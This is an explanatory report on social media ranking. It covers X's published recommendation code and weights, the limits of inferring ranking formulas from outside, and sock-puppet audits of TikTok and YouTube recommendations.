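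X didn't keep to the four-week schedule either. Its second release came on May 15, more than 16 weeks after the first. It included code for placing advertisements in the feed, which Musk had promised for January, and a small trained version of Phoenix with two layers, in a file of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders could now run the ranking process without training a model first and see how its parts worked together, but the small model's predictions differ from those of the model that ranks people's feeds.

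### The weights published in August 2026

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, the next release, on August 13, made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the working value weights and the filters for problematic content.

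Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists twenty weights from this release. A reply or a quote counted for 5, a repost for 1 and opening a link for 0.2. Clicking through to the author's profile counted for nothing, though in 2023 it was worth 12 if the viewer then liked or replied to something. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, listed many of the weights again in December. The table compares values that appear in both lists.

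| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the link | 20 | 20 |
| Shares by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 | 4 |
| Likes | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicks | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 | −234 |

Even with the weights published, people disagreed about what they meant. According to a comment in X's code, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Rare actions have low predicted probabilities, so they need large weights to affect the score. Yet *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) claimed in its headline that copying a link was worth 40 times as much as a like.

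If, hypothetically, the average chance of a like is 3% and the average chance of a copied link is 0.02%, likes add 0.015 to a typical score and copied links add only 0.004, despite their larger weight. An outsider would need the real averages to tell how far a weight reflects X's priorities and how far it corrects for an action's rarity. For example, a block carries little more than half the penalty of a mute. X may consider blocks less serious, or its model may predict them more often.

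The weights can also mislead because they apply to different units. The smallest non-zero weight, 0.004, applies to each second of predicted viewing time. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like added in August. In October, Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Such models could reorder the feed without any change to the published weights.

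### The rules that people still set

X said it had removed every hand-engineered signal. This fits its description of the model if the claim covers only the signals the model uses to judge relevance. X also said it had removed "most heuristics", or hand-written rules of thumb, but many remain.

The May version of the code listed ten filters that removed posts before scoring and two that acted after selection. They covered old posts, muted keywords, paywalled posts and spam, among other things. X gave no numbers in its description for the penalty on repeated authors or for another rule that adjusted the scores of posts from strangers.

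The August release supplied those numbers. If k is the number of higher-placed posts by the same author, the published settings match this multiplier:

m(k) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. This reduction never takes a post below 25% of its score. The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If one such account has three posts that would each score 0.40, their final scores are 0.30, 0.19 and 0.13. An original post with a score of 0.20 from someone the viewer follows would rank second, although the model's score for it was half that of each of the other three.

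*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several other rules in the August code:

- Replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows also lose 25% of their score, so only original posts from those accounts avoid the discount.
- One post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
- A final step trades score against variety, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would consider only the score.
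- Posts by authors the viewer doesn't follow must pass 26 additional visibility checks.

Another rule brings back something very like a hand-engineered signal. If the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original, X adds 15 to the weight of 5 for a reply. A 4% chance of a reply then adds 0.80 to the score instead of 0.20. The model may well have learned from people's histories that they reply to friends. But X had to decide separately that such replies should count for more, because the model only predicts how likely they are.

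X also had to accommodate outside demands. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the relevant law. Without the published code, someone studying the feed might notice that the posts were missing but would have trouble learning why.

### How the formula changed after August

X updated the code much more often in the autumn. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* traces the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes increased the penalty by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that people were adjusting the weight by hand.

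The penalty for a predicted "not interested" became weaker relative to likes between August and December. Mick describes the penalty as larger, and it did grow by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42%. One predicted "not interested" therefore cancelled 79 predicted likes in December, down from 86 in August. Only the ratios between weights affect the order that the sum produces, so a change to a single weight is easy to misread.

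The December update also shows X adding factors again. It changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines. X had labelled certain fast replies as spam, then in November exempted replies to posts that mentioned the replier by name. In December it also exempted people answering someone who had replied to them. The rule that promotes new posts now covers authors with up to 50,000 followers, but shows each post only to people who read its language.

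X's published code includes a rule, left switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity". X said it had eliminated hand-designed signals of this kind, although this one would act outside the ranking model.

Switches like this limit what readers can learn from even detailed code. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it wrote in its description of the reply label that predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Mick found the code that looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates, but not the last switch that would make the ranking use them. He thought it was probably on, but no one can confirm that from the public code. If it is, a post with the reply label that gained 0.80 from predicted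 replies would lose all of it.

Even the number of predictions is uncertain. X's description in May listed 15, while the guide from skills.sh listed 18 in the code from earlier in the year. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found about 60 in August, and Mick counted 31 scores in December. X probably added and removed some, but the counts may also differ because only some include predictions with a weight of zero.

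### What the learned model hides

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the new design had moved more decisions into neural networks, where even X's own engineers could not understand them. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, said that the 2023 version, by contrast, calculated scores from actual numbers of likes and shares. That overstates the change, because the 2023 formula also used probabilities predicted by a neural network.

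The new code reveals less than the 2023 code mainly because of its inputs. A reader of the 2023 code could go through the signals by name and ask why Twitter measured each one. The new model's main input is a list of past actions, and any signals it derives from them are unnamed. *X just open sourced its algorithm* found no visible boost for Musk or for paying accounts in the May code, but warned that the trained model could contain one.

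A model could favor one person's posts without anyone deliberately designing it to. If an earlier system used a multiplier to show that person's posts to far more people, the training data would contain more reactions to them, and the model might learn to expect reactions to that author. Some of the multiplier's effect could then remain in the learned parameters after engineers deleted it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that the training data was one of the main things he would want to see, since a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of its design.

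An auditor with the trained model could test for this by changing only the author of a post and comparing the predictions. Anyone can try this on the small model that X released in May. A result there would be a reason to test the production model, but it wouldn't prove that the production model behaves the same way.

### Openness and verification

Musk's case for the releases is that "No other social media companies do this", and Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation algorithm. The August release strengthened his case, since neither Meta nor Google has published comparable numbers. X also began letting frequent posters download a file showing whether its systems had labeled their account or posts, and said its engineers would consider code changes proposed by the public.

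The critics made their strongest complaints before August. Thickstun called the January release "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency while making real auditing impossible. Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms to test other ways of ranking, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* judged that X had disclosed more than other networks but not enough for outsiders to verify it. It also suggested that pressure from EU regulators had influenced the timing.

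X has since addressed the complaint about missing weights and part of the complaint about the model. But outsiders still can't reproduce a person's feed without that person's history and the pool of candidate posts, and a copy of these would soon be out of date. X can reuse a set of scored posts for three minutes before it gathers and scores a new set, so two requests a few minutes apart may draw on different candidates.

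The public code also cannot prove that X runs it. Several Slashdot readers raised this objection in August, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on the live system. In his July announcement, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A single inspection would find only the settings in force that day, so the reviewers would also need a history of the live settings to catch a temporary change like the one reported in February 2023.

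## What can be worked out about a combined score from outside

Most people who study a feed have no published weights, so they have to infer the formula from which posts appeared and in what order. Even for a formula far simpler than any real one, the order would leave much undetermined.

### What an order reveals about the weights

Suppose a feed ranks posts only by a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a like and a comment, and an observer somehow knows both predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has an unknown weight, c. If post A (20% for a like and 2% for a comment) appears above post B (8% and 6%), then 0.20 + 0.02c must exceed 0.08 + 0.06c, so c is below 3. If post C (10% and 5%) appears above post D (15% and 2%), c must also be above 1.67. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

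Observed rankings can narrow down only the ratio between the weights, because weights of 1 and 2 produce the same order as 10 and 20. Plan and Vershynin (2011) studied the same problem in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*. Each measurement there records only whether a weighted sum is positive or negative, which gives no information about the overall size of the weights.

An observer cannot work out some ratios between weights, no matter how many comparisons they collect. For example, a formula might use two on/off signals, whether a post comes from a friend (weight 1) and whether it has a photograph.

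| Post | Score if a photograph counts 0.5 | Score if a photograph counts 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, photograph | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Friend, no photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stranger, photograph | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Stranger, no photograph | 0 | 0 |

The order is the same in both columns, and no other kind of post exists that would make the orders differ. Plan and Vershynin give a more extreme example. If two signals can only be +1 or −1, weights of 1 and 0 always give a total with the same sign as weights of 1 and ½, even though the first pair ignores the second signal.

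Boosts also make scores ambiguous, because a post with a score of 0.4 and no boost ranks the same as a post with a score of 0.2 doubled by a boost. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) analyses a similar problem in search, where clicks depend on a result's relevance multiplied by the chance that someone looks at its position. Doubling one and halving the other would leave the clicks unchanged. Researchers can recover relevance, up to a common scale, only if enough results have appeared in more than one position to link all the positions together. Similarly, someone trying to measure a boost needs comparable posts with and without it.

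The weights are even harder to work out when signals move together. Suppose the predicted chance of a share is always half the predicted chance of a comment, x. Weights of 4 for comments and 2 for shares give 4x + 2(x/2) = 5x. Weights of 5 and 0, or 0 and 10, give the same score, so collecting more posts of the same kind can't separate the three rules. An outsider needs posts with a different ratio, and could for instance find or write some that attract comments but few shares. The platform itself can change one weight in an A/B test.

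### Counting the interactions

In a plain sum, each signal has the same effect whatever the others are. An observer who can't assume the score is a plain sum has to consider combinations of signals. Twenty on/off signals have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one per second. Ten thousand signals form 49,995,000 pairs, which would take 19 months at the same rate. They also form about 167 billion groups of three.

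The structure of the formula can greatly reduce this work. If 20 factors simply add up, 21 numbers describe the whole rule, one for the effect of each factor and one for the starting value. Allowing every pair of factors to interact raises the total to 211, which is still manageable.

The weights are also easier to recover if most of them are zero. Plan and Vershynin show that when only s of n weights are nonzero, the number of random comparisons needed grows in proportion to s·log²(n/s), which is about 770 for 20 relevant signals out of 10,000. The actual number needed is 770 times a constant that depends on the desired accuracy, and in their bound halving the error multiplies that constant by 32. The observer must also be able to measure all 10,000 signals, and the signals must vary independently, which they don't in real posts. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) makes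 the last condition precise for a related model. Sparsity can't help if two different sparse sets of weights imply the same score differences in every comparison the observer has seen, as with the comments and shares above.

Choosing the comparisons can matter as much as their number. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied objects ranked by their distance from an unknown point. With 1,000 objects in five dimensions, their method needs on the order of 50 chosen comparisons to find the full order, while random comparisons would have to cover nearly all of the 499,500 pairs. Plan and Vershynin need far fewer random comparisons because they settle for approximate weights. Someone scrolling through a feed is in the weaker position because the platform chooses the comparisons.

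Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed *SPEX* to find which words or passages jointly determine a language model's answer. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time miss the combined effect of "never" and "fails". Methods that check every interaction can handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that a few interactions, each among a few inputs, explain most of the output. But it has to run the model tens of thousands of times with chosen inputs removed, and no feed lets an outsider do that.

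Ranking formulas contain several features that break these assumptions:

- A multiplier's effect depends on everything else in the score. A demotion of 0.5 takes 0.40 off a score of 0.80 but only 0.05 off a score of 0.10.
- A cap hides differences, because every post above it gets the same score.
- A threshold has no effect until a post crosses it. X's unused "negativity" rule would do nothing at six reposts per 100 likes and remove 70% of the score at eight.
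- A rule that requires ten conditions at once acts in one of 1,024 combinations, so testing the conditions one at a time would never reveal it.

Because Facebook's scores had no upper limit, an outsider watching the highest-scoring posts might also have wrongly concluded that Facebook did not demote posts.

### Imitation and attribution

Instead of trying to recover the formula, an auditor could train a model to reproduce its results. Google's engineers had this kind of copying in mind when they said that rivals could work out the company's signals from its data. A good copy predicts what will rank first, but it may use different signals from the platform's. In the earlier example, a copy that gives comments a weight of 5 and ignores shares would produce the same ranking as a platform that gives shares a weight of 10 and ignores comments. If the platform then removed shares from its formula,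 its ranking would no longer hold, but the copy would predict no change.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that this also weakens an audit in a dispute. Copies that make identical predictions can give different explanations, so a company can attribute an unwelcome finding to the auditor's choice of copy.

Even with the original model, an auditor can't always reliably rank its signals by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when signals are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay stable when engineers retrain it, and place every signal above or below every other. For two interchangeable signals, retraining reverses their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the data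 can't separate two signals. An auditor could then say that comments and shares jointly explain a result, but not which of the two matters more.

The clearest evidence on recommender systems comes from *FunnelAudit*, in which Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built film and shopping recommenders from public data so that they could rerun every stage. Nine retrieval routes each propose up to 200 items, another step combines the lists, and a ranking model picks the top ten. For one user, the film *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th, so it was not shown. One route had never proposed it, and switching that route off changed nothing.

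But the route had been supporting competitors. When Li and colleagues switched off three other routes, the film stayed out. When they then switched off this route as well, the film rose to sixth. They call a component responsible if some set of other changes makes it decisive without changing the outcome. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), which is 1/4 here.

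Across 258,809 cases, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible components. The full search required 512 configurations per request, and each added route would double that number.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of combining the nine lists. On the film data, two of these methods disagreed about whether an item reached the top ten in only 2.39% of cases. But when both left an item out, 54% of the routes responsible under either method were responsible under only one. An auditor who used one method as a copy of the other would have matched its top-ten decisions 97.6% of the time but been largely wrong about what caused them.

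The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 93% of the films in the test never reached the top ten, and a copy that always predicted exclusion would have scored nearly as well. The finding still counts against treating accurate predictions as proof of understanding. However, the experiment covers small reconstructed systems, and Li and colleagues did not test changes to the ranking model itself. At least 89.8% of the excluded items would not have reached the top ten under any combination of switches.

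### Unseen histories and a moving target

The examples so far assumed the observer knew the model's predictions. In practice, these depend on each viewer's history, which outsiders rarely have. A comment term of 0.60 could come from a weight of 10 and a 6% chance of a comment, or from a weight of 5 and a 12% chance.

*Auditing the audits*, a simulation study, shows how this can mislead. The researchers trained models on the behaviour of volunteers who had donated their Twitter data, then built feeds for 6,363 accounts that followed French politics. They scored each post by adding its predicted chance of a like to its predicted chance of a retweet, with no term for politics. Posts by far-right members of parliament still appeared 69.6% more often than in a chronological feed. Someone who saw only that result might have suspected that the formula included a boost for the right.

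When the researchers divided users by political leaning, the ranking mostly favoured politicians each group already agreed with. Oddly, far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians. A second measure, hostility to elites, explained this exception, because those users and politicians had similar scores on it. The simulation is much simpler than Twitter's real system and can't show why Twitter amplified anyone. But its true formula is known, so we can tell that the obvious reading of the totals would have been wrong.

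Platforms also change their rules while outsiders are collecting data. If comparisons from one week imply that c is below 3 and those from the next imply that it is above 4, no single weight fits both, and the observer may wrongly conclude that the formula isn't a weighted sum. X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits more than three and a half years later and had trouble reproducing the findings.

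A company could also change its system in response to an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers every model consistent with the answers an auditor has received, since the company could switch to any of them undetected. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of 1,000 posts and finds that the platform has demoted 20. If the company can treat the other 800 however it likes, the overall share of demoted posts could be anything from 2% to 82%. Knowing the form of the model narrows this range, because a simple formula can't treat every post separately. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) derives worst-case limits and finds that checking more examples brings diminishing returns, and that some room for manipulation remains until the auditor has checked nearly all the examples that matter.

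### What each level of access can answer

| Access | A question it can answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Did this pattern appear in these feeds? | Whether a missing post scored badly or was never a candidate |
| Queries the auditor chooses | How does the result change when one input changes? | Which component caused the change, and what happens on untested inputs |
| Internal scores | How much did each term add for this post? | Why the model made those predictions |
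| Code, trained model and data | What would another rule have ranked first? | How people would have reacted to that order |
| Live experiments | How does changing the rule affect behaviour? | Slow effects, and whether the change was good for people |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the second level black-box access and argues that it supports only limited conclusions. Queries can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that a fault is absent. Black-box auditors also can't study components separately, such as a filter that acts before or after the main model. Someone who only watches a feed has even less access, because they can't choose the candidate posts.

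Numerical scores reveal much more about a formula than a ranked order does, because each score gives an equation rather than an inequality. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used such equations to copy logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Copying a model with d weights and a constant takes d + 1 suitable queries, and the researchers recovered their test models exactly with 41 queries on average. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time, though its parameters need not match the original's.

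Auditors need the trained model to see what a deployed system does, because the same data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Design documents can still prompt useful questions. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit might have pushed Facebook to justify giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Casper and colleagues add that records of internal tests help auditors trace a problem to a decision. They propose letting auditors work on a company's premises or run analyses on its servers, so that the company keeps control of the model.

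Even complete access to the software can't replace a live experiment for learning how people will respond. Pinterest's engineers had that access and still mispredicted some users' responses to new weights.

### Auditing outcomes without the weights

Many auditors don't need to recover the formula. A regulator may only want to know whether a feed departs too far from an acceptable one. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) proposed a test for this that requires only black-box access, so it still works after the platform changes its algorithm.

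*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) sets out such a procedure. The auditor obtains the platform's feed and a baseline feed for the same user, estimates some property of each, and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. When the property is a single number, the platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)² × I > 2χ²/m

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates, m is the number of posts in each feed, and χ² is a standard statistical cut-off that depends on the false-alarm rate the regulator will accept. The term I measures how much one post reveals about the property, and the auditor calculates it for each feed. Suppose the property is the share of political posts that favour one party. With 50 posts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the right-hand side is 0.154. If 25 posts in the baseline feed favour the party, a platform feed with 34 such posts scores 0.149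 and passes, while one with 35 scores 0.190 and fails.

Cen and Alur argue more broadly for starting with black-box tests, because the results describe the system in use, the same test can work on different platforms, and the company keeps its trade secrets. When a rule is about outcomes, these advantages are substantial, and knowing the weights might add little.

The hard part is then choosing the baseline and the property to test. A chronological feed is a common baseline, but *Auditing the audits* notes that it favours people who post often. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause, and Cen and Alur accept that black-box evidence can't establish a developer's intentions. The feed with 35 posts could result from a deliberate boost for the party or from a viewer who often likes its posts, and removing a boost would fix only the first case.

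## Audits with automated test accounts

Researchers who can't see a ranking formula can still control the information a platform has about a viewer. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts with set behaviour and record what the platform shows each one. The main advantage of this method is that the researchers know everything each account has watched on the platform. Christian Sandvig and colleagues included it in an early typology of algorithm audits in 2014, alongside other methods such as reading a platform's code.

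### Building and running the accounts

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) divides an audit with automated test accounts into three steps: creating and training the accounts, collecting recommendations, and testing hypotheses about them.

A large TikTok audit from New York University Abu Dhabi shows how much work it takes to run automated test accounts. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the presidential election. Each account had its own phone, a common American name and a stated age of 22 to 24. TikTok infers location from GPS and the internet connection, so the researchers faked the GPS location and routed the connection through their own servers to make each phone appear to be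 in New York, Texas or Georgia. They wiped the phones after every run.

Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, spending a minute on each. After a 24-hour pause, they watched ten videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, on the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the partisan videos and served as a neutral baseline.

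The accounts received 284,093 recommendations, too many for people to label. Three language models therefore classified the video transcripts by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample. Only 26.2% of the recommendations had transcripts, so students labelled samples of videos without them to see whether the gap distorted the results. Fewer of these videos were political, but the political ones had a similar partisan mix.

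Many runs failed, and the researchers kept 323 of 567. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the team's Texas phones lost their connection for weeks while nobody was available to fix them. TikTok also suspended some accounts. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer run to the length of the shorter one. They had planned to exclude accounts that watched fewer than 500 recommended videos, but lowered the minimum to 150. Data collection ended after November 11, 2024, when TikTok stepped up its detection of bots.

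Timing matters because platforms constantly add new material. Chandio and colleagues synchronized their YouTube accounts so that each reached the same point within a few seconds of its counterpart. They also ran several identical accounts at once, because two accounts with the same history can still receive different recommendations, partly because one may be in an A/B test. A difference between two groups of accounts is therefore informative only if it is larger than the differences within each group.

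### How quickly TikTok responds to an interest

A simple use of the method is to measure how fast a feed adapts. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025; published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026) used 42 accounts, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to determine whether it matched the account's interest. The account liked matching videos, rewatched them up to three times and followed their creators. It skipped other videos after playing 5% to 10% of each one.

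| Interest | Average number of videos before the feed shifted | Share of all videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

Most feeds shifted within 200 videos, which the researchers equate to about an hour and a half of viewing. They had wanted to compare these feeds with those of accounts that had no interests, but TikTok removed such accounts during the experiment. Instead, they compared each feed with its own videos before the shift and with the feeds of accounts that had the other interest. Food made up only 2.3% to 3.6% of the videos in five of the gaming runs, compared with 52.3% for the food accounts.

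The researchers then modelled the order of the videos. Let a be the probability that a matching video follows a non-matching one, and b the probability that it follows another matching one. If both stay constant, the long-run share of matching videos is

share = a / (1 + a − b)

The chance that the next video would be about gaming was 0.67 after a video on another subject and 0.684 after a gaming video, so watching one gaming video barely changed it. At those rates, gaming's long-run share of the feed was 0.67 / (1 − 0.684 + 0.67), or 68%, and about a third of the feed stayed on other subjects.

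Accounts that saw more matching videos also saw fewer different hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 among the gaming accounts. Part of this is expected, since gaming videos tend to repeat gaming hashtags. The correlation doesn't show that the rest of the feed became less varied.

The difference between gaming and food is harder to explain. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming may attract more engagement, that TikTok may have more gaming videos, or that its system may classify them more easily. The researchers' language model may also have identified gaming from hashtags more reliably, which would make the measured difference larger than the real one.

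The experiment also doesn't show which action TikTok used to infer the accounts' interest, because the accounts always combined likes, rewatches and follows. Researchers could measure the effect of each action with separate groups of accounts that only liked, only rewatched or only followed. They still couldn't determine each action's weight in the formula, since different formulas can produce the same feed.

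### Why audits of YouTube contradict one another

Many early studies of YouTube didn't examine personalised recommendations. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that most studies started from chosen videos without accounting for the viewer's history.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, addressed this with 100,000 trained sock puppets. Each was a browser session that watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five categories between very left and very right. The researchers estimated a video's political slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter:

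slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L count how often those people followed well-known figures on the right and left. A video with an R of 18 and an L of 6 would score 0.5 and fall in the "right" category, below the 0.6 at which "very right" began.

The first video on the homepage was very left 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts. Across the eight recommendations visible without scrolling, the shares fell to 33.6% and 48.0%, so the result depends on how many recommendations an auditor counts.

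The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations from one video to another. The videos became only slightly more extreme. The share of recommendations from channels that other researchers had classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon, grew but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, 36.1% of all accounts, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, encountered such a recommendation.

These figures are compatible because each account watched about 54 videos in this part of the test. If every video had an independent 1% chance of being problematic, 42% of accounts would see at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42). A headline could accurately report either the small share of videos or the large share of accounts, but the choice would give readers very different impressions.

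Audits have also disagreed about YouTube's overall political lean. For centrist accounts in Haroon and colleagues' study, 44.4% of first recommendations were right or very right. The same year, the team that later studied TikTok published an audit titled *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. That audit used 360 registered accounts and different political categories, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

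Chandio and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They trained accounts on 32 videos that were either popular, averaging 5.9 million views, or niche, averaging 25,000. Each account then watched a popular or niche "seed" video and followed recommendations for ten steps.

Changing all 32 training videos shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 0.84 million to 1.82 million views, after allowing for ordinary variation between identical accounts. Changing only the seed video shifted it by 1.51 million to 2.87 million. The seed, as the most recent video, could therefore outweigh everything the account had watched before. Auditors who started from a niche video might blame YouTube for promoting obscure material when their own choice of seed had produced much of the effect.

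The number of steps also affected the results. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views immediately after the seed video and 6.0 million at the tenth level. Previous researchers had disagreed about whether YouTube favours popular videos, and two teams could reach opposite conclusions because one stopped earlier than the other.

Some shortcuts appeared not to distort the results. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between registered accounts and browsers that merely kept YouTube's cookies, or between accounts that watched 10% of each training video and those that watched more. These shortcuts would make audits much cheaper, and the cookie result supports Haroon and colleagues' use of unregistered browsers. But the comparison of registered accounts with cookies used only four sets of recommendations on each side. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.90 million to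 0.99 million views, so it could have missed an effect as large as that of changing the training videos in one of the earlier tests.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer's own choices

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that ordinary audits can't measure the recommender's effect because they don't show what a user would have watched without it. A recommender that gives partisan videos to a partisan user may still make that user's viewing less partisan, if the user would have chosen even more partisan videos unaided.

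Their method starts with a real person's viewing history. Four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube has the same information about each. One account then watches the next 60 videos that the person actually chose. The other three pick theirs by a rule: the top recommendation in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculate

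preference = y(person's path) − y(rule's path)

where y is how far to the right the videos are on average. In an invented example, the person's own path scores 0.15 and the path through the top recommendations scores 0.10. An ordinary audit would see only the 0.10 and might conclude that YouTube pushes people to the right. The comparison gives a preference of 0.05, which means that following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices did.

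The researchers ran this experiment on 125 histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. The estimated preference was positive under all three rules, at 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation and 0.016 for a random one. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos.

A second experiment tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. When accounts switched from mostly far-right news to moderate news, far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a longer far-right history. The fast change in the sidebar fits Chandio and colleagues' finding about the most recent video.

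These results are consistent with those of Haroon and colleagues, because recommendations can match a viewer's politics and still be milder than what that viewer would have chosen.

"Preference" is a little too strong a word, however, because the people in the panel used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, and YouTube had probably suggested some of the videos on their "own" path. The experiment compares following recommendations by rule with how people really use the site, and can't show what they would watch if YouTube recommended nothing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019.

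### The partisan skew on TikTok

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok treated Democratic and Republican accounts symmetrically. For each account, they took the share of political videos that favoured Republicans or attacked Democrats and subtracted the share that did the reverse. If treatment were symmetrical, the two groups' average scores would add up to zero.

In a hypothetical example, Republican accounts get 60% Republican-aligned and 10% Democratic-aligned videos, for a score of +0.50. Democratic accounts get 18% Republican-aligned and 48% Democratic-aligned videos, for a score of −0.30. The two scores add up to +0.20, a skew towards Republicans.

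The real skew was also about 0.2. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material aligned with their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material aligned with the other side. These figures appear to be percentage points, because they add up to roughly the total skew. The gap in own-side material was statistically significant in all three states. Both groups received more own-side material as the election approached, but the skew stayed fairly stable.

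Videos attacking an account's own party made up most of the difference in opposing material. TikTok showed Democratic accounts anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, but showed Republican accounts anti-Republican videos only 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones.

### Rival explanations for the skew

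To test whether the skew arose simply because Republican videos were more popular, the researchers simulated feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, plays, followers and similar measures, sometimes favouring recent videos. The paper gives the number of models as 48 in one place and 39 in another. None produced a skew as large as the real one, and many leaned Democratic. This is good evidence that popularity doesn't fully explain the skew. But the simulations drew only on videos that TikTok had already shown the accounts, and they were much simpler than a system that predicts each viewer's response.

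Another possible explanation was that Democrats engage more with Republican videos than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which could lead TikTok to show Democrats more Republican videos. Comments showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those on Democratic videos, while Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those on Republican videos.

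The training itself may have been unequal. The researchers matched the parties' channels by followers and likes, and found that the training videos were similar in how often they concerned the election and in the comments they drew. They also adjusted for Republican accounts having watched fewer training videos. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers partly by the kind of creator they watch, that difference could have caused some of the skew even if the system ignored party.

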